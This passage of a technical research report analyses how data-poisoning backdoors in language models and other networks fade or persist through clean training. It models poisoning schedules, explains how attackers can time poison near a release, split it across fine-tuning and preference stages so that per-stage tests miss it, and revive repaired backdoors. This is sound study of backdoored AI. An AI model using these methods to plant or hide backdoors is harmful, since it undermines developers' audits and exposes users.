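| Zhan and colleagues | 30 billion | Fine-tuning | 3,000 supervised steps, then reinforcement learning | ASR of 7% to 20% |

What the clean data teach seems to matter more than the amount of clean training, which doesn't explain the pattern. Hu and colleagues' agents went through more than 40 times as many supervised steps as Pythia did in its simulated safety training, with larger batches, and half of the attempts with the file path still succeeded. Pythia's examples targeted the backdoor's behaviour directly, and in Zhang and colleagues' models the behaviour that disappeared, harmful compliance, was the one the safety data opposed. But ordinary example answers also oppose gibberish, and the gibberish backdoor survived. Zhang and colleagues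 suggest another possible reason why harmful compliance failed. Their models had received only about 5% of the full pretraining and may not have been capable enough to learn it properly.

The training stage at which a backdoor is inserted doesn't predict whether it survives either. Backdoors from pretraining survived in some experiments and disappeared in others, and those from fine-tuning usually weakened without vanishing. Zhang and colleagues note that *Sleeper Agents* inserted its backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, so its finding that they persist may not apply to backdoors from a small amount of poison scattered through pretraining.

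Evidence on model size is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the ASR rose with size. With the file-path trigger and one attempt, it was 0.7% for the smallest model and 51% for the largest. Larger models may forget more slowly, learn the backdoor better, or both. Zhang and colleagues saw an effect of size mainly for prompt copying. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the 30-billion-parameter model retained less than the 7-billion-parameter one, but the larger model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so the two differ in more than size.

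The studies also disagree partly because they define "persist" differently. Zhang and colleagues count a backdoor as persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, and Hu and colleagues include one that worked on 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts. Neither that backdoor nor any of the three in Zhan and colleagues' main experiment would meet the 50% threshold used in the image experiments. The lower standard is reasonable for an agent that can leak credentials, since a single success may be enough, but a backdoor that meets it could still have been weakened by clean training.

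The clearest remaining conflict is that backdoors resisted safety training in *Sleeper Agents*, while safety training overwrote the harmful-compliance backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' study. The two studies differed in model size, training, amount of poison and backdoor behaviour, so an experiment would have to vary these one at a time to find out which was responsible.

### Current frontier models

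None of these experiments measured how quickly a backdoor fades in a current frontier model. Souly and colleagues did not post-train their largest models, which had 13 billion parameters. The Claude model in *Sleeper Agents* and GPT-3.5-turbo are old commercial models, and their backdoors came from fine-tuning. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how its fine-tuning service changed GPT-3.5-turbo's weights, so outsiders can't tell whether the backdoor was in the whole model or in a small adapter, which might be easier to overwrite.

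Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the models they tested, because the attack success rate rose with every increase in model size. But they tested only three sizes, the largest about seven times the smallest, and frontier models are far larger. Many developers also add a midtraining stage between pretraining and post-training, with a larger share of high-quality data. The effect of midtraining on backdoors is unknown.

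The question also matters to companies that build on someone else's model. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 from the openly available model Kimi K2.5. According to Zhan and colleagues, Cursor continued pretraining, added a short stage of supervised fine-tuning and finished with large-scale reinforcement learning. The researchers' experiments imitate the last two stages on a small scale, so they don't show how much of an inherited backdoor Cursor's much larger training would remove. They also don't show whether Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor.

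Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and test them after all training is finished. If developers also tested the intermediate checkpoints, they could directly measure how fast the backdoors fade instead of extrapolating from small models.

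## How the timing and rate of poisoning change the result

An attacker with a fixed number of poisoned samples can deliver them early or late, in one burst, or spread over many updates. The toy model of fading can compare these schedules if it also includes a gain. Every update still removes a share d of the backdoor's strength s, and each poisoned update also adds an amount g:

after a clean update: s_new = (1 − d) · s

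after a poisoned update: s_new = (1 − d) · s + g

The examples below use the invented values d = 0.02 and g = 1, so strength has a half-life of 34 updates. The backdoor counts as live (its ASR is above the chosen threshold) whenever its strength is at least 4.

### Ten poisoned updates on four schedules

Suppose the attacker can poison ten of the next 100 updates.

| Schedule | Poisoned updates | Updates on which the backdoor is live | Strength after update 100 |
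|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Every fifth, up to update 50 | 47 | 2.4 |
| Burst | 46 to 55 | 46 | 3.7 |
| Late | Every fifth, from update 55 | 23 | 6.6 |
| Spread out | Every tenth | 15 | 4.7 |

The best schedule depends on what the attacker wants. Early poisoning exposes users for the longest time, but the backdoor has faded by update 100. Late poisoning gives the strongest backdoor at the end, which suits an attacker who cares about one released version. Spread-out poisoning looks weak here because the backdoor is still getting stronger. If the attacker kept poisoning every tenth update, the backdoor would stay active from the 11th poisoned update on.

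In real training, d and g change over time. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) cites experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which a one-round attack lasted longer when the shared model had already converged. A converged model changes little from round to round, so d is smaller. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) also notes that the success of a one-round attack depends on the stage of training.

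Poisoning can continue without a persistent attacker, because a system that stores old examples may replay poisoned ones. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026), an attacker can make this more likely by influencing which examples the system keeps. In the toy model, replayed poison that adds only 0.08 points per update holds the backdoor's strength at 4 indefinitely, because each update removes the same amount.

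Results can vary a lot even with the same dose and schedule. In one test by Hu and colleagues, the rare-string trigger appeared at random positions in the prompt. After supervised fine-tuning, their largest model had a mean ASR of 16.2%, with a reported range of 3.9% to 26.0%.

### Twenty samples at the start or at the end

Souly and colleagues tested the order of poisoned samples with their harmful-compliance backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, placing the samples at random, all at the start, or all at the end of the training data. The poisoned samples came with an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse. The rest of the data was harmless instructions.

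Twenty poisoned samples were enough at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, where 100 or more were very effective. The toy model can't produce this result with a constant g, because late poison has less time to fade and so always leaves a backdoor at least as strong as early poison does.

The researchers conclude that clean fine-tuning made the backdoor harder to learn but didn't completely remove one the model had already learned. As evidence, they found that late poisoning needed fewer samples after about 1,000 clean examples than after about 10,000. They call this path dependence and suspect that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to where the backdoor is harder to reach, but they have no good explanation for why. In the toy model, this would mean g falls during clean fine-tuning.

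This result calls for some caution because a figure caption in the same paper describes poison at the start as "mostly ineffective" and evenly spread poison as the most successful. The caption is consistent with the text only if the 20 early samples left a fairly weak backdoor. Early poison also stops working if enough clean training follows, as happened in the runs with 100,000 clean examples.

Spreading the poison may have worked best because it influenced more training steps. The batch size was 32, so a block of 20 poisoned samples and 20 refusals fills little more than one batch. Scattered among 10,000 examples, most of the 20 poisoned samples would fall in different batches. The researchers proposed the same explanation for dense batches in Pythia. It doesn't explain the difference between poisoning at the start and at the end, because both blocks were the same size.

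Pythia showed no clear path dependence, since later checkpoints were about as easy to poison as earlier ones. But each attack used thousands of poisoned samples, so the experiments would not have revealed an increase in the number required from 20 to 100.

The learning rate matters too. It was constant in the ordering experiment, but when Souly and colleagues lowered it steadily towards zero, poisoning at the end of training became much less successful because the last steps were so small. In GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate 16-fold reduced the number of poisoned samples needed for an ASR above 80% from 90 to 20.

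A higher learning rate also speeds up fading. If it doubles both g and d in the toy model, a burst of five poisoned updates reaches a strength of 9.2 instead of 4.8, but the average strength under long, regular poisoning stays the same. A higher learning rate therefore helps an attacker with only a short window more than one who can poison the model for months.

### When the count matters and when the rate matters

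If a backdoor fades between poisoned updates, the rate of poisoning must matter as well as the number of poisoned samples. Yet the finding that about 250 documents can backdoor models of very different sizes suggests that only the number matters. The toy model shows when the rate matters and when only the number does.

Under long-running poisoning, the average strength settles where gains and losses balance. If a share p of updates is poisoned, the average gain per update is p · g and the average loss is d times the average strength, so

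average strength = p · g / d

Poisoning one update in ten gives the backdoor an average strength of 5, above the threshold of 4. Poisoning one in twenty gives an average of only 2.5, and the backdoor never goes live, however many updates are poisoned at that rate. But five poisoned updates in a row raise the strength to 4.8, and the backdoor then stays live for nine clean updates.

| Spacing of poisoned updates | Poisoned updates needed to reach a strength of 4 | Highest strength possible |
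|---|---|---|
| Every update | 5 | 50 |
| Every second | 5 | 25 |
| Every fifth | 5 | 10.4 |
| Every tenth | 7 | 5.5 |
| Every 14th | 15 | 4.1 |
| Every 20th | Never | 3.0 |

As long as at least one in five updates is poisoned, the backdoor needs the same number of poisoned updates to become live, because it fades so little between them. At lower rates it needs more, and at one in 15 or lower it never becomes live.

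The same reasoning applies to a fixed number N of poisoned updates spread evenly over a run of n updates. The final strength is about

s = g · N · (1 − e^(−dn)) / (dn)

If dn is much smaller than 1, the run is too short for much fading, so s is close to g · N and depends only on the poisoned count N. If dn is much larger than 1, s is close to g · N / (dn), so it depends on the poisoned share N/n.

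*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) varied the dataset size while keeping the number of poisoned samples fixed. Contrastive learning teaches a model to match related examples. With 300 poisoned samples, the attack success rate was consistent in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million examples. With 75, it stayed high up to about a million examples, where the poisoned samples were 0.0075% of the data, but fell at 2 and 3 million, where they were less than 0.004%. The 300 samples never made up less than 0.01%, so they might also have become less effective in a dataset several times larger than 3 million.

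*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes a similar limit for ordinary facts, called the "learnability threshold". If the interval between repetitions of a fact is longer than this threshold, a language model doesn't learn the fact, however often it recurs. Models trained with smaller batches forgot faster and had a shorter threshold. Forgetting followed a power law, which slows down over time, so the toy model, which keeps d constant, probably underestimates how much old poison still contributes.

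Fine-tuning results are close to the pure count pattern. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 poisoned samples to raise the ASR of GPT-3.5-turbo above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They summarised these runs with the formula

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where β is the number of poisoned samples and n the size of the dataset. In this formula, 100 times more data raises the β needed for an ASR of 80% by only about a sixth. They warn that small changes to the data could produce a different formula. But each training step used one example, so the largest runs had 100,000 steps, and very little of the backdoor can have faded per step.

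### Irregular turns in federated learning

A federated server usually picks participants at random, so attackers can't keep to a regular schedule. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) distinguishes this case from a fixed-frequency attack, in which one attacker takes part every f rounds. Researchers often test the fixed-frequency version because its results vary less. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) notes that with many participants and few attackers, the number of rounds until an attacker is next picked approximately follows a geometric distribution, in which each round has the same chance of including one.

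The limits in the table are less sharp when poisoned updates arrive at random. When exactly every tenth update is poisoned, the toy backdoor's strength settles into a range from 4.6 to 5.5 and never drops below the threshold of 4. If each update instead has a 10% chance of being poisoned, the average strength is still 5, but it falls below 4 about a quarter of the time because of long gaps between poisoned updates. At 5%, the backdoor is active about a tenth of the time because poisoned updates sometimes cluster, although a regular schedule at that rate would always fail. Tests that poison updates at fixed intervals can therefore make a frequent attacker look more reliable than it would be with random timing, and an infrequent one look harmless.

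Random selection is particularly harmful to attacks that need coordination. Dao and colleagues think it partly explains their poor results with the attack that splits a trigger patch among several attackers. The original test of that attack selected all the attackers together at regular intervals, but Dao and colleagues selected each one independently, so the pieces of the trigger rarely arrived together.

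The number of rounds an attacker must poison also depends on the size of its updates. In *Neurotoxin* (2022), an ordinary attack needed at least 40 poisoned rounds to reach an ASR of 100% for every trigger, whereas the scaled-up update used by Bagdasaryan and colleagues nearly did so in one. A very strong backdoor can also survive longer gaps between attacks. *Venomancer* (2024) reports an ASR of 99.8% on CIFAR-10 at an attack frequency of 1 and 96.5% at a frequency of 10, which apparently means one attack every ten rounds.

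### Poison split between training stages

An attacker can also split the poison between stages of training. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned supervised fine-tuning and the preference training that follows it. They tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using a trigger phrase that made the models comply with harmful requests. When only the fine-tuning data contained poison, clean preference training brought the ASR close to zero in every model.

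Poisoning both the fine-tuning and preference data was much more effective than poisoning the preference data alone. In the smallest model, poisoning the preference data alone gave an ASR of 100% only when 2% of that data was poisoned. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples in fine-tuning and 1% of the preference data gave a high ASR faster than poisoning 1.5% of the preference data alone. But the 0.5% and 1% are shares of different datasets, so the combined budget may not contain the same number of poisoned samples as the 1.5% budget.

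Combining poisoned datasets mattered even more with reinforcement learning, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the answers. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had no meaningful effect by itself, but the attack succeeded when the attacker had also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in the earlier stage.

The toy model offers a simple explanation. A backdoor that has faded to a strength of 3 is no longer live, and new poison that adds 2 points wouldn't create a live backdoor in a clean model either. Together they bring the strength to almost 5. A developer who tests the poison from each stage separately could therefore dismiss both as harmless.

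### When more clean data strengthens the backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports cases in which clean data was necessary to create a backdoor, whereas in the toy model clean updates can only weaken one. The researchers instructed a language model to answer only in German, had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists, which contained no German words. After training on 5,000 of the lists alone, the copy never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 clean lists written for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

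Their explanation is that Michael's name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned samples. The model can't tell which one goes with the unusual behaviour, and training favours the task because it is the larger feature. Clean samples of the same task without the name show that the task isn't responsible. The researchers express this in a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary prompts with the trigger is

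L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, and a and c describe how strongly training resists changing the model. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned samples alone and 0.76 for the same samples with 100,000 clean ones. If the clean data is unrelated to the poisoned task, q is zero and adding more clean data doesn't change L.

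The poisoned share can therefore be too high as well as too low. In datasets of 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. For identical tasks, the formula puts the peak at about half, so it predicts the rise and fall better than it predicts where the peak occurs. The effect also weakened when batches contained less than one poisoned sample on average.

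This isn't a general exception to fading, because all the data came in a single fine-tuning run and the experiments didn't test what happens if the clean samples arrive in a later update. The clean data also seems to mainly help the backdoor spread to new kinds of input. Clarke and colleagues trained a digit classifier to label the digits 0 to 4 as 7 when they carried a white patch. The patch almost always worked on those digits with or without clean data. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of them raised the ASR on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the attacker had never poisoned, from 9.8% to 60.5%.

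### A Markov chain of planting and fading

When attackers can act only on random turns, the useful measure is the share of time the backdoor is live. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) calculates this with a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A model owner delegates each training step to one outside trainer, picked at random, who is malicious with probability p and honest with probability q = 1 − p.

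Planting the backdoor takes τ malicious steps. Once live, it survives π honest steps in a row, and the next one pushes its ASR below the threshold. A malicious step before that restores it to full strength and restarts the count. The average time for which the backdoor stays live is therefore the average wait for π + 1 consecutive honest steps:

μ_A = (1 − q^(π+1)) / (p · q^(π+1))

The average number of steps needed to first plant a backdoor falls between two extremes, depending on how much honest steps undo partial progress. In the attacker's best case, they undo none of it, and planting takes τ/p steps on average. In the worst case, a single honest step erases all of it, so the attacker needs τ malicious steps in a row, which takes (1 − p^τ)/(q · p^τ) steps on average.

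A backdoor that has just faded is only one malicious step from being live again. In the best case it stays there, and the average gap μ_R until its return is 1/p. In the worst case, an honest step sends it back to the beginning, which makes the average gap 1/p^τ. Over a long run, live periods and gaps alternate, so

share of time live = μ_A / (μ_A + μ_R)

In the best case, this simplifies to 1 − q^(π+1), the probability that at least one of the last π + 1 steps was malicious.

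In the paper's table of examples, the column for the gap μ_R appears to contain the time to the first planting instead. For p = 0.5, τ = 10 and π = 5, it lists the first planting times, 20 and 2,046 steps, when the gaps should be 2 and 1,024. The table's shares of time, 98.4% and 11.0%, match the correct gaps, so the error doesn't affect the results.

Seddik and colleagues fitted τ = 2 and π = 27 to a patch backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 30% of each malicious batch poisoned and an ASR threshold of 50%. The following figures are this report's own calculations from their formulas and fitted values. With p = 0.1, the backdoor stays live for 181 steps on average. The gap between live periods lasts 10 steps in the best case and 100 in the worst, so the backdoor is live between 64% and 95% of the time.

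| Malicious share p | Live in the attacker's worst case | Live in its best case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 25% |
| 5% | 14% | 76% |
| 10% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

The range is narrow when attackers are common, but very wide when they are rare. At 1%, most of the uncertainty comes from how much partial progress survives, which is an assumed input to the chain.

### Does one malicious step restore full strength?

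The toy model supports this assumption. A malicious step on a live backdoor starts from above the threshold, whereas the step that first made the backdoor live started from below it. If both steps add the same gain, the backdoor is stronger after the later one. The chain does not include this extra strength, because its backdoor never survives more than π honest steps.

The omission can have a large effect. With g = 1, d = 0.02 and a threshold of 1.14, planting a backdoor in the toy model also takes two poisoned steps, and the backdoor then survives 27 clean ones. If 10% of steps are malicious, the backdoor's strength averages 5 and it is live more than 99% of the time. So 95% isn't a strict upper limit if repeated poisoning keeps adding to the backdoor's strength.

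The worst case also looks too pessimistic for these values. One honest step is unlikely to erase a half-planted backdoor when a complete one takes 28 to fade. In the toy version, the second malicious step can still activate the backdoor up to 96 honest steps after the first. If real fading is similarly gradual, the true share is closer to the top of the range.

However, malicious steps may not always restore the backdoor's full lifespan of 28 honest steps. Seddik and colleagues trained a classifier for 10,000 steps with half the trainers malicious and no audits, and its ASR repeatedly dipped and recovered. With p = 0.5, the longest run of honest steps would usually be only about 13, so any dip below 50% would suggest that the preceding malicious steps hadn't restored the full lifespan.

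The paper's comparison with experiments is inconclusive. The average ASR stayed between the two theoretical curves in runs that included auditing, but those curves show the probability that the ASR is at least 50%, which is a different quantity. The researchers had also calibrated τ and π on their experiments, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

### If the attacker knows the release date

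Seddik and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know when training will end, so the attacker has to poison throughout and hope that the backdoor is active when the owner releases the model. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew the end date could avoid fading by poisoning only the last steps.

In a 1,000-step run of the chain, again with p = 0.1, τ = 2 and π = 27, an attacker who poisons at every opportunity poisons about 100 steps and has a 64% to 95% chance that the backdoor is live at release. An attacker who waits for the last 28 steps poisons only about three and has a 22% to 78% chance. Starting 50 steps before release means about five poisoned steps and raises the best-case chance from 78% to 93%. In the best case, then, knowing the release date gives the attacker nearly the same chance of success with a twentieth of the poisoned steps, which leaves far fewer for an audit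 to catch.

These attackers still depend on the owner to pick them. An attacker who could choose its turns would need only the last two steps, and no amount of earlier honest training would protect the model. A contractor guaranteed a place at the end of the schedule would be in this position, as would someone who can control when poisoned text enters a dataset.

An attacker can poison the model only until outside data and updates stop entering it, which may be well before the public release. If the owner finishes with 28 trusted clean steps, the chain predicts that the backdoor will be below the threshold at release, though not necessarily gone. A learning rate that falls towards zero also makes last-minute poisoning less effective, as Souly and colleagues found. But it makes earlier poison fade more slowly too, so an attacker who knows the training schedule might do best to poison the model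 shortly before the rate falls.

A product such as Composer, which gets a new version as often as every five hours, has no single release date for an attacker to guess. Each version reaches users, so the attacker benefits whenever the backdoor is live, and the long-run share of time it is live is the more relevant measure. An attacker who wants to strike at a particular moment can still time a burst of poisoning, because the burst only has to end a few updates before that moment.

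## Why some backdoors last, and whether a faded one is gone

An attacker who can't keep poisoning a model needs a backdoor that fades slowly. Researchers have built such backdoors in federated models, continually trained classifiers and language models. Their experiments also help explain why ordinary backdoors fade.

Let L_b be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's answer. If clean training moves the weights by δ, this loss changes by about

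ΔL_b ≈ G_b·δ + ½ h |δ|²

Here G_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and h is that loss's curvature in the direction of δ. A backdoor can last because clean training hardly changes the weights it depends on, which keeps both terms small. It can also last because clean training lowers the backdoor's loss too, which makes the first term negative, or because that loss is so flat that even a large change in the weights raises it very little.

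### Weights that clean updates rarely change

A few weights usually account for most of the size of a clean gradient. The attack in *Neurotoxin* avoids those weights and stores the backdoor in ones that honest participants rarely change. In a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts, a standard backdoor's ASR fell below 50% after 11 clean rounds and reached zero after 24. The Neurotoxin backdoor's ASR stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170.

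If the standard backdoor's attack success rate had kept halving every 11 rounds, it would still have been about 22% after 24 rounds. It was lower than that, so the decline must have sped up, as it does in the toy model of fading.

The durable backdoor still dropped below 50% before most devices had contributed once. The system had 8,000 devices and picked ten per round, so at most 670, about 8%, took part in those 67 rounds. The gain in this experiment was also unusually large, since the paper's general claim across ten tasks is that the method can double a backdoor's lifespan.

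In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) tested the role of stable weights more directly. They trained an image classifier on five tasks in turn, each with two classes from CIFAR-10. After the first task, they selected the 200 neurons that mattered most for it and another 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and those of the random neurons by 0.36.

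Guo and colleagues then placed a backdoor in either the important neurons or random ones. Its loss stayed low through all five tasks when it was in the important neurons, but rose sharply from the second task on when it was in random ones. They ran these experiments with 20 random seeds and varied only the backdoor's location, so the results are better evidence than a comparison between two entirely different attacks.

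The most important weights change least. One reason is that the tasks used largely separate neurons, with at most 6.4% overlap between any two. Another is that the training method replayed old examples and restricted updates that would harm earlier tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such protection, so it may change these weights more.

### Features shared with ordinary data

Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that honest participants' data overwrites a backdoor sooner when it resembles the backdoor's trigger. Dai and Li (2023) tested this in *Chameleon* by removing certain classes of images from the honest participants' data. Their backdoor made a federated classifier label cars in front of striped walls as birds. The backdoor lasted much longer when the later data contained no ordinary cars, and faded sooner when it contained no birds. Removing any other class made little difference.

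Suppose a backdoor makes a model label triggered pictures of cars as birds. Training on ordinary cars works against the backdoor, because they look much like triggered ones but have the label "car". Training on birds strengthens the features that the model uses to recognise birds, which helps to maintain the backdoor if the model also detects some of those features in triggered pictures. The attack in *Chameleon* therefore makes the model's internal representation of triggered pictures less like that of cars and more like that of birds. Its backdoors lasted 1.2 to 4 times as long as those of earlier attacks, but Dai and Li expect later training to erase any such backdoor in the long term.

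They also varied how much poison the attacker used in each training batch. More poison lowered the average ASR and shortened the lifespan. Their explanation is that a model trained mostly on poisoned pictures doesn't learn how these differ from pictures of ordinary cars, which then quickly overwrite the backdoor. This could also explain why heavy poisoning shortened lifespans in the drifting-image experiments. But the batch size was fixed, so additional poisoned pictures again replaced clean ones, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more poison from the effect of fewer clean pictures.

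Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, applied a related idea to language models. They chose a trigger whose backdoor gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient of an ordinary task, judging whether a film review is positive, so a clean training step on that task should also lower the backdoor's loss. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.60 for their trigger and 0.20 for an ordinary trigger made of rare words. After clean fine-tuning on film reviews, the ASR was still 100% for their trigger but had fallen from 100% to 70% for the rare-word trigger.

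This only partly supports the idea. A cosine of 0.20 is still positive, so clean training should have strengthened the ordinary backdoor too, but more slowly. Instead, its ASR fell by 30 percentage points. Cui and colleagues compared the gradients at the model's last layer, which may be a poor guide to what happens across all the weights during a whole training run.

Their other comparison, with a trigger optimised for attack success but not for the ordinary task, is more convincing. That trigger's ASR started at 100% in all three models tested, but fell to between 15% and 29% after two stages of clean fine-tuning. Optimising the trigger was therefore not enough to make the backdoor last.

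### Flat regions of the loss

Suppose that poisoning leaves the model at a low point of the backdoor's loss, where G_b is zero. Moving the weights by a distance r then raises the loss by about ½hr². If the ASR falls below the chosen threshold once the loss has risen by R, the weights can move a distance of

r = √(2R/h)

before the backdoor's lifespan ends. A quarter of the curvature therefore allows twice the distance. If clean updates keep moving the weights in one direction at a steady pace, this doubles the lifespan. If each update moves them in a random direction, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of updates, so the lifespan quadruples.

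Only curvature in the directions that clean training moves the weights affects whether a backdoor lasts. A backdoor could be extremely sensitive to changes in some weights and still last if clean updates don't change those weights.

Curvature also limits what aligned gradients can do. Cui and colleagues derive an upper bound on the backdoor's loss after clean training,

L_b(θ + δ) ≤ L_b(θ) + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG cos φ

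where Δ is the largest possible size of the update, G is a bound on the gradients, φ is the angle between them and υ is a positive constant. They define β as a limit on how fast the loss can change, but in this formula it acts as a limit on curvature. They conclude that with perfectly aligned gradients, clean training can't raise the backdoor's loss. With cos φ = 1, however, the bound guarantees this only if Δ is at most 2υG/β. The guarantee therefore fails for large updates, and the flatter the loss, the larger the update it covers.

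There is some indirect evidence that narrow regions make backdoors fragile. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image classifier, the first clean rounds apparently moved the model out of the backdoored region, although the model later returned to it.

Flatness is hard to separate from strength. With the usual loss for classifiers, curvature shrinks as the model becomes more certain of its answer, so a stronger backdoor also tends to look flatter. A fair test would plant backdoors that differ in curvature but push the model's scores equally far towards the attacker's answer, since matching only their ASRs wouldn't be enough. It would then apply the same clean updates to each.

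### How long is "persistent"?

Researchers call many of these backdoors durable or persistent, but they tested them for very different lengths of time.

| Experiment | Clean training after poisoning | ASR of standard backdoors | ASR of the backdoor designed to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neurotoxin*, next-word prediction | More than 170 rounds | Below 50% after 11 rounds | Below 50% after 67 rounds |
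| Guo and colleagues, image classification | Four tasks | 73% to 75%, averaged over the tasks | 90%, averaged over the tasks |
| Cui and colleagues, language models | Two stages of fine-tuning | 0% to 29% at the end | 99% to 100% at the end |

The image row compares attacks under one continual-learning method. Guo and colleagues tested their own attack in 36 combinations of training method, network and dataset, over sequences of five or ten tasks, and reported ASRs between 82% and 95%. In a separate ten-task test with a text classifier, the ASR averaged 93% and was lowest after the last task, at 85%.

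They write that older attacks fail after two or three new tasks, and illustrate this with a picture of a dog that the model again classifies correctly. But an attack whose ASR had dropped to zero from the third of five tasks onwards could average at most 40% over the five, not 73% to 75%, so the older backdoors must have kept working on many other pictures. The new attacker also controls the whole training process for one task, whereas a standard data-poisoning attacker controls only some of the examples.

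This test involved a lot of training, but the data changed only four times. If each task received the 100 passes that the paper describes, the model processed about 4 million pictures during the four clean CIFAR-10 tasks, compared with 1.75 million in 14 updates of the drifting-image experiments. Based on the projection argument, a backdoor would probably be less likely to survive a test with many small, varied tasks.

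In one of the ten-task tests, the ASR fell by up to 1.4 percentage points per task on average. At that constant rate, it would take more than 30 tasks to fall from 97% to 50%. But ASR often falls slowly at first and then faster, so nine clean tasks are too few to show whether the backdoor would last that long.

The training method also affects whether a backdoor lasts. In class-incremental learning, a model must distinguish all the classes it has learned so far without being told which task a picture comes from. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (2026) reports that neurons important for one task do not stay stable in this setting, which undermines the assumption behind Guo and colleagues' attack. The paper finds more stable structure in the network's early layers and bases a new attack on it. This attack kept a high ASR on every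 benchmark, while older attacks weakened substantially.

Guo and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in a small network trained on handwritten digits. Its earlier layers changed more than its last one under five of the six training methods, so a defender can't assume that long-lasting backdoors are always in the same part of a network.

Cui and colleagues used language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The first stage of clean fine-tuning used the same film-review task as the backdoor, and the second used programming and mathematics problems. They don't report how many training steps either stage took, so the stages can't be compared in length with the thousands of steps in Zhan and colleagues' agent experiment. The two stages show that this backdoor survives some fine-tuning, but not that it would survive years of updates.

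The near-perfect result also depended on the clean film reviews mixed into the second stage to keep the model from forgetting the earlier task. Without them, the ASR in the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, and accuracy on film reviews fell from 88% to 81%. Developers who try to preserve a model's earlier skills may therefore also preserve a backdoor attached to one of them, even if every example they replay is clean.

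Cui and colleagues measure persistence as the final ASR divided by the initial ASR, which can be misleading. One backdoor, made by directly editing a model's weights, had an ASR of 49% at first and 55% at the end. They count this as 100% persistence, although the backdoor failed on about half of the triggered inputs both times.

### Backdoors that return after a repair

When a repaired model has a low attack success rate (ASR), researchers can investigate how much of the backdoor remains by training the model on a small amount of new poisoned data and seeing how quickly the backdoor returns.

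Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, did this with image classifiers. They first used existing repair methods to bring the ASR close to zero. Then they trained each model for five passes on 1,000 pictures, including less than 1% of the number of poisoned pictures used to plant the backdoor. If the original attack had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, that would be fewer than 25 poisoned pictures.

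The backdoors came back quickly. The average recovery in ASR was about 82% after a method that removes suspicious neurons and about 85% after one that fine-tunes the network and resets its last layer. A model that had never been poisoned kept a low ASR after the same training, which suggests that the few poisoned pictures revived the old backdoor rather than planting a new one.

Min and colleagues also mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the original backdoored one. With existing repair methods, the ASR rose above 20% once somewhat more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored model. The repairs had moved the weights just far enough to lower the ASR, and moving them a short way back undid much of the effect.

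An attacker may not need to change a repaired model's weights to revive its backdoor. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) altered the trigger slightly so that it worked again on repaired models. Across six repair methods on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 17% with the original trigger. With an altered trigger, it rose to 94% if the attacker could see the model's weights and 60% if the attacker could only query the model.

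The control experiment makes these figures less impressive. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of alteration also fooled models that had never been poisoned, with an ASR of 85% for an attacker who could see the weights and 57% for one who couldn't. The old backdoor may therefore account for only 9 and 3 percentage points, and most of the effect could come from ordinary weaknesses in almost any image classifier. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, the differences between poisoned and never-poisoned models were much larger, at 31 and 27 points.

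Zhu and colleagues also compared how the neurons most involved in the backdoor respond to the trigger in a repaired model and in the original backdoored one. Their backdoor existence coefficient measures how similar the responses are, from 0 for a clean model to 1 for the backdoored one. Many repaired models had a high coefficient despite an ASR near zero, and altered triggers usually worked better on models with a higher coefficient. Computing it requires the trigger, the original backdoored model and a clean one, which a defender rarely has.

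Min and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a better control. At first, their altered triggers also worked on clean models, so they changed the search to penalise alterations that fooled a model from which they had thoroughly removed the backdoor. The resulting triggers raised the ASR of repaired models by 66 percentage points on average but had little effect on models that had never been poisoned. The repairs must therefore have left something specific to the backdoor in place.

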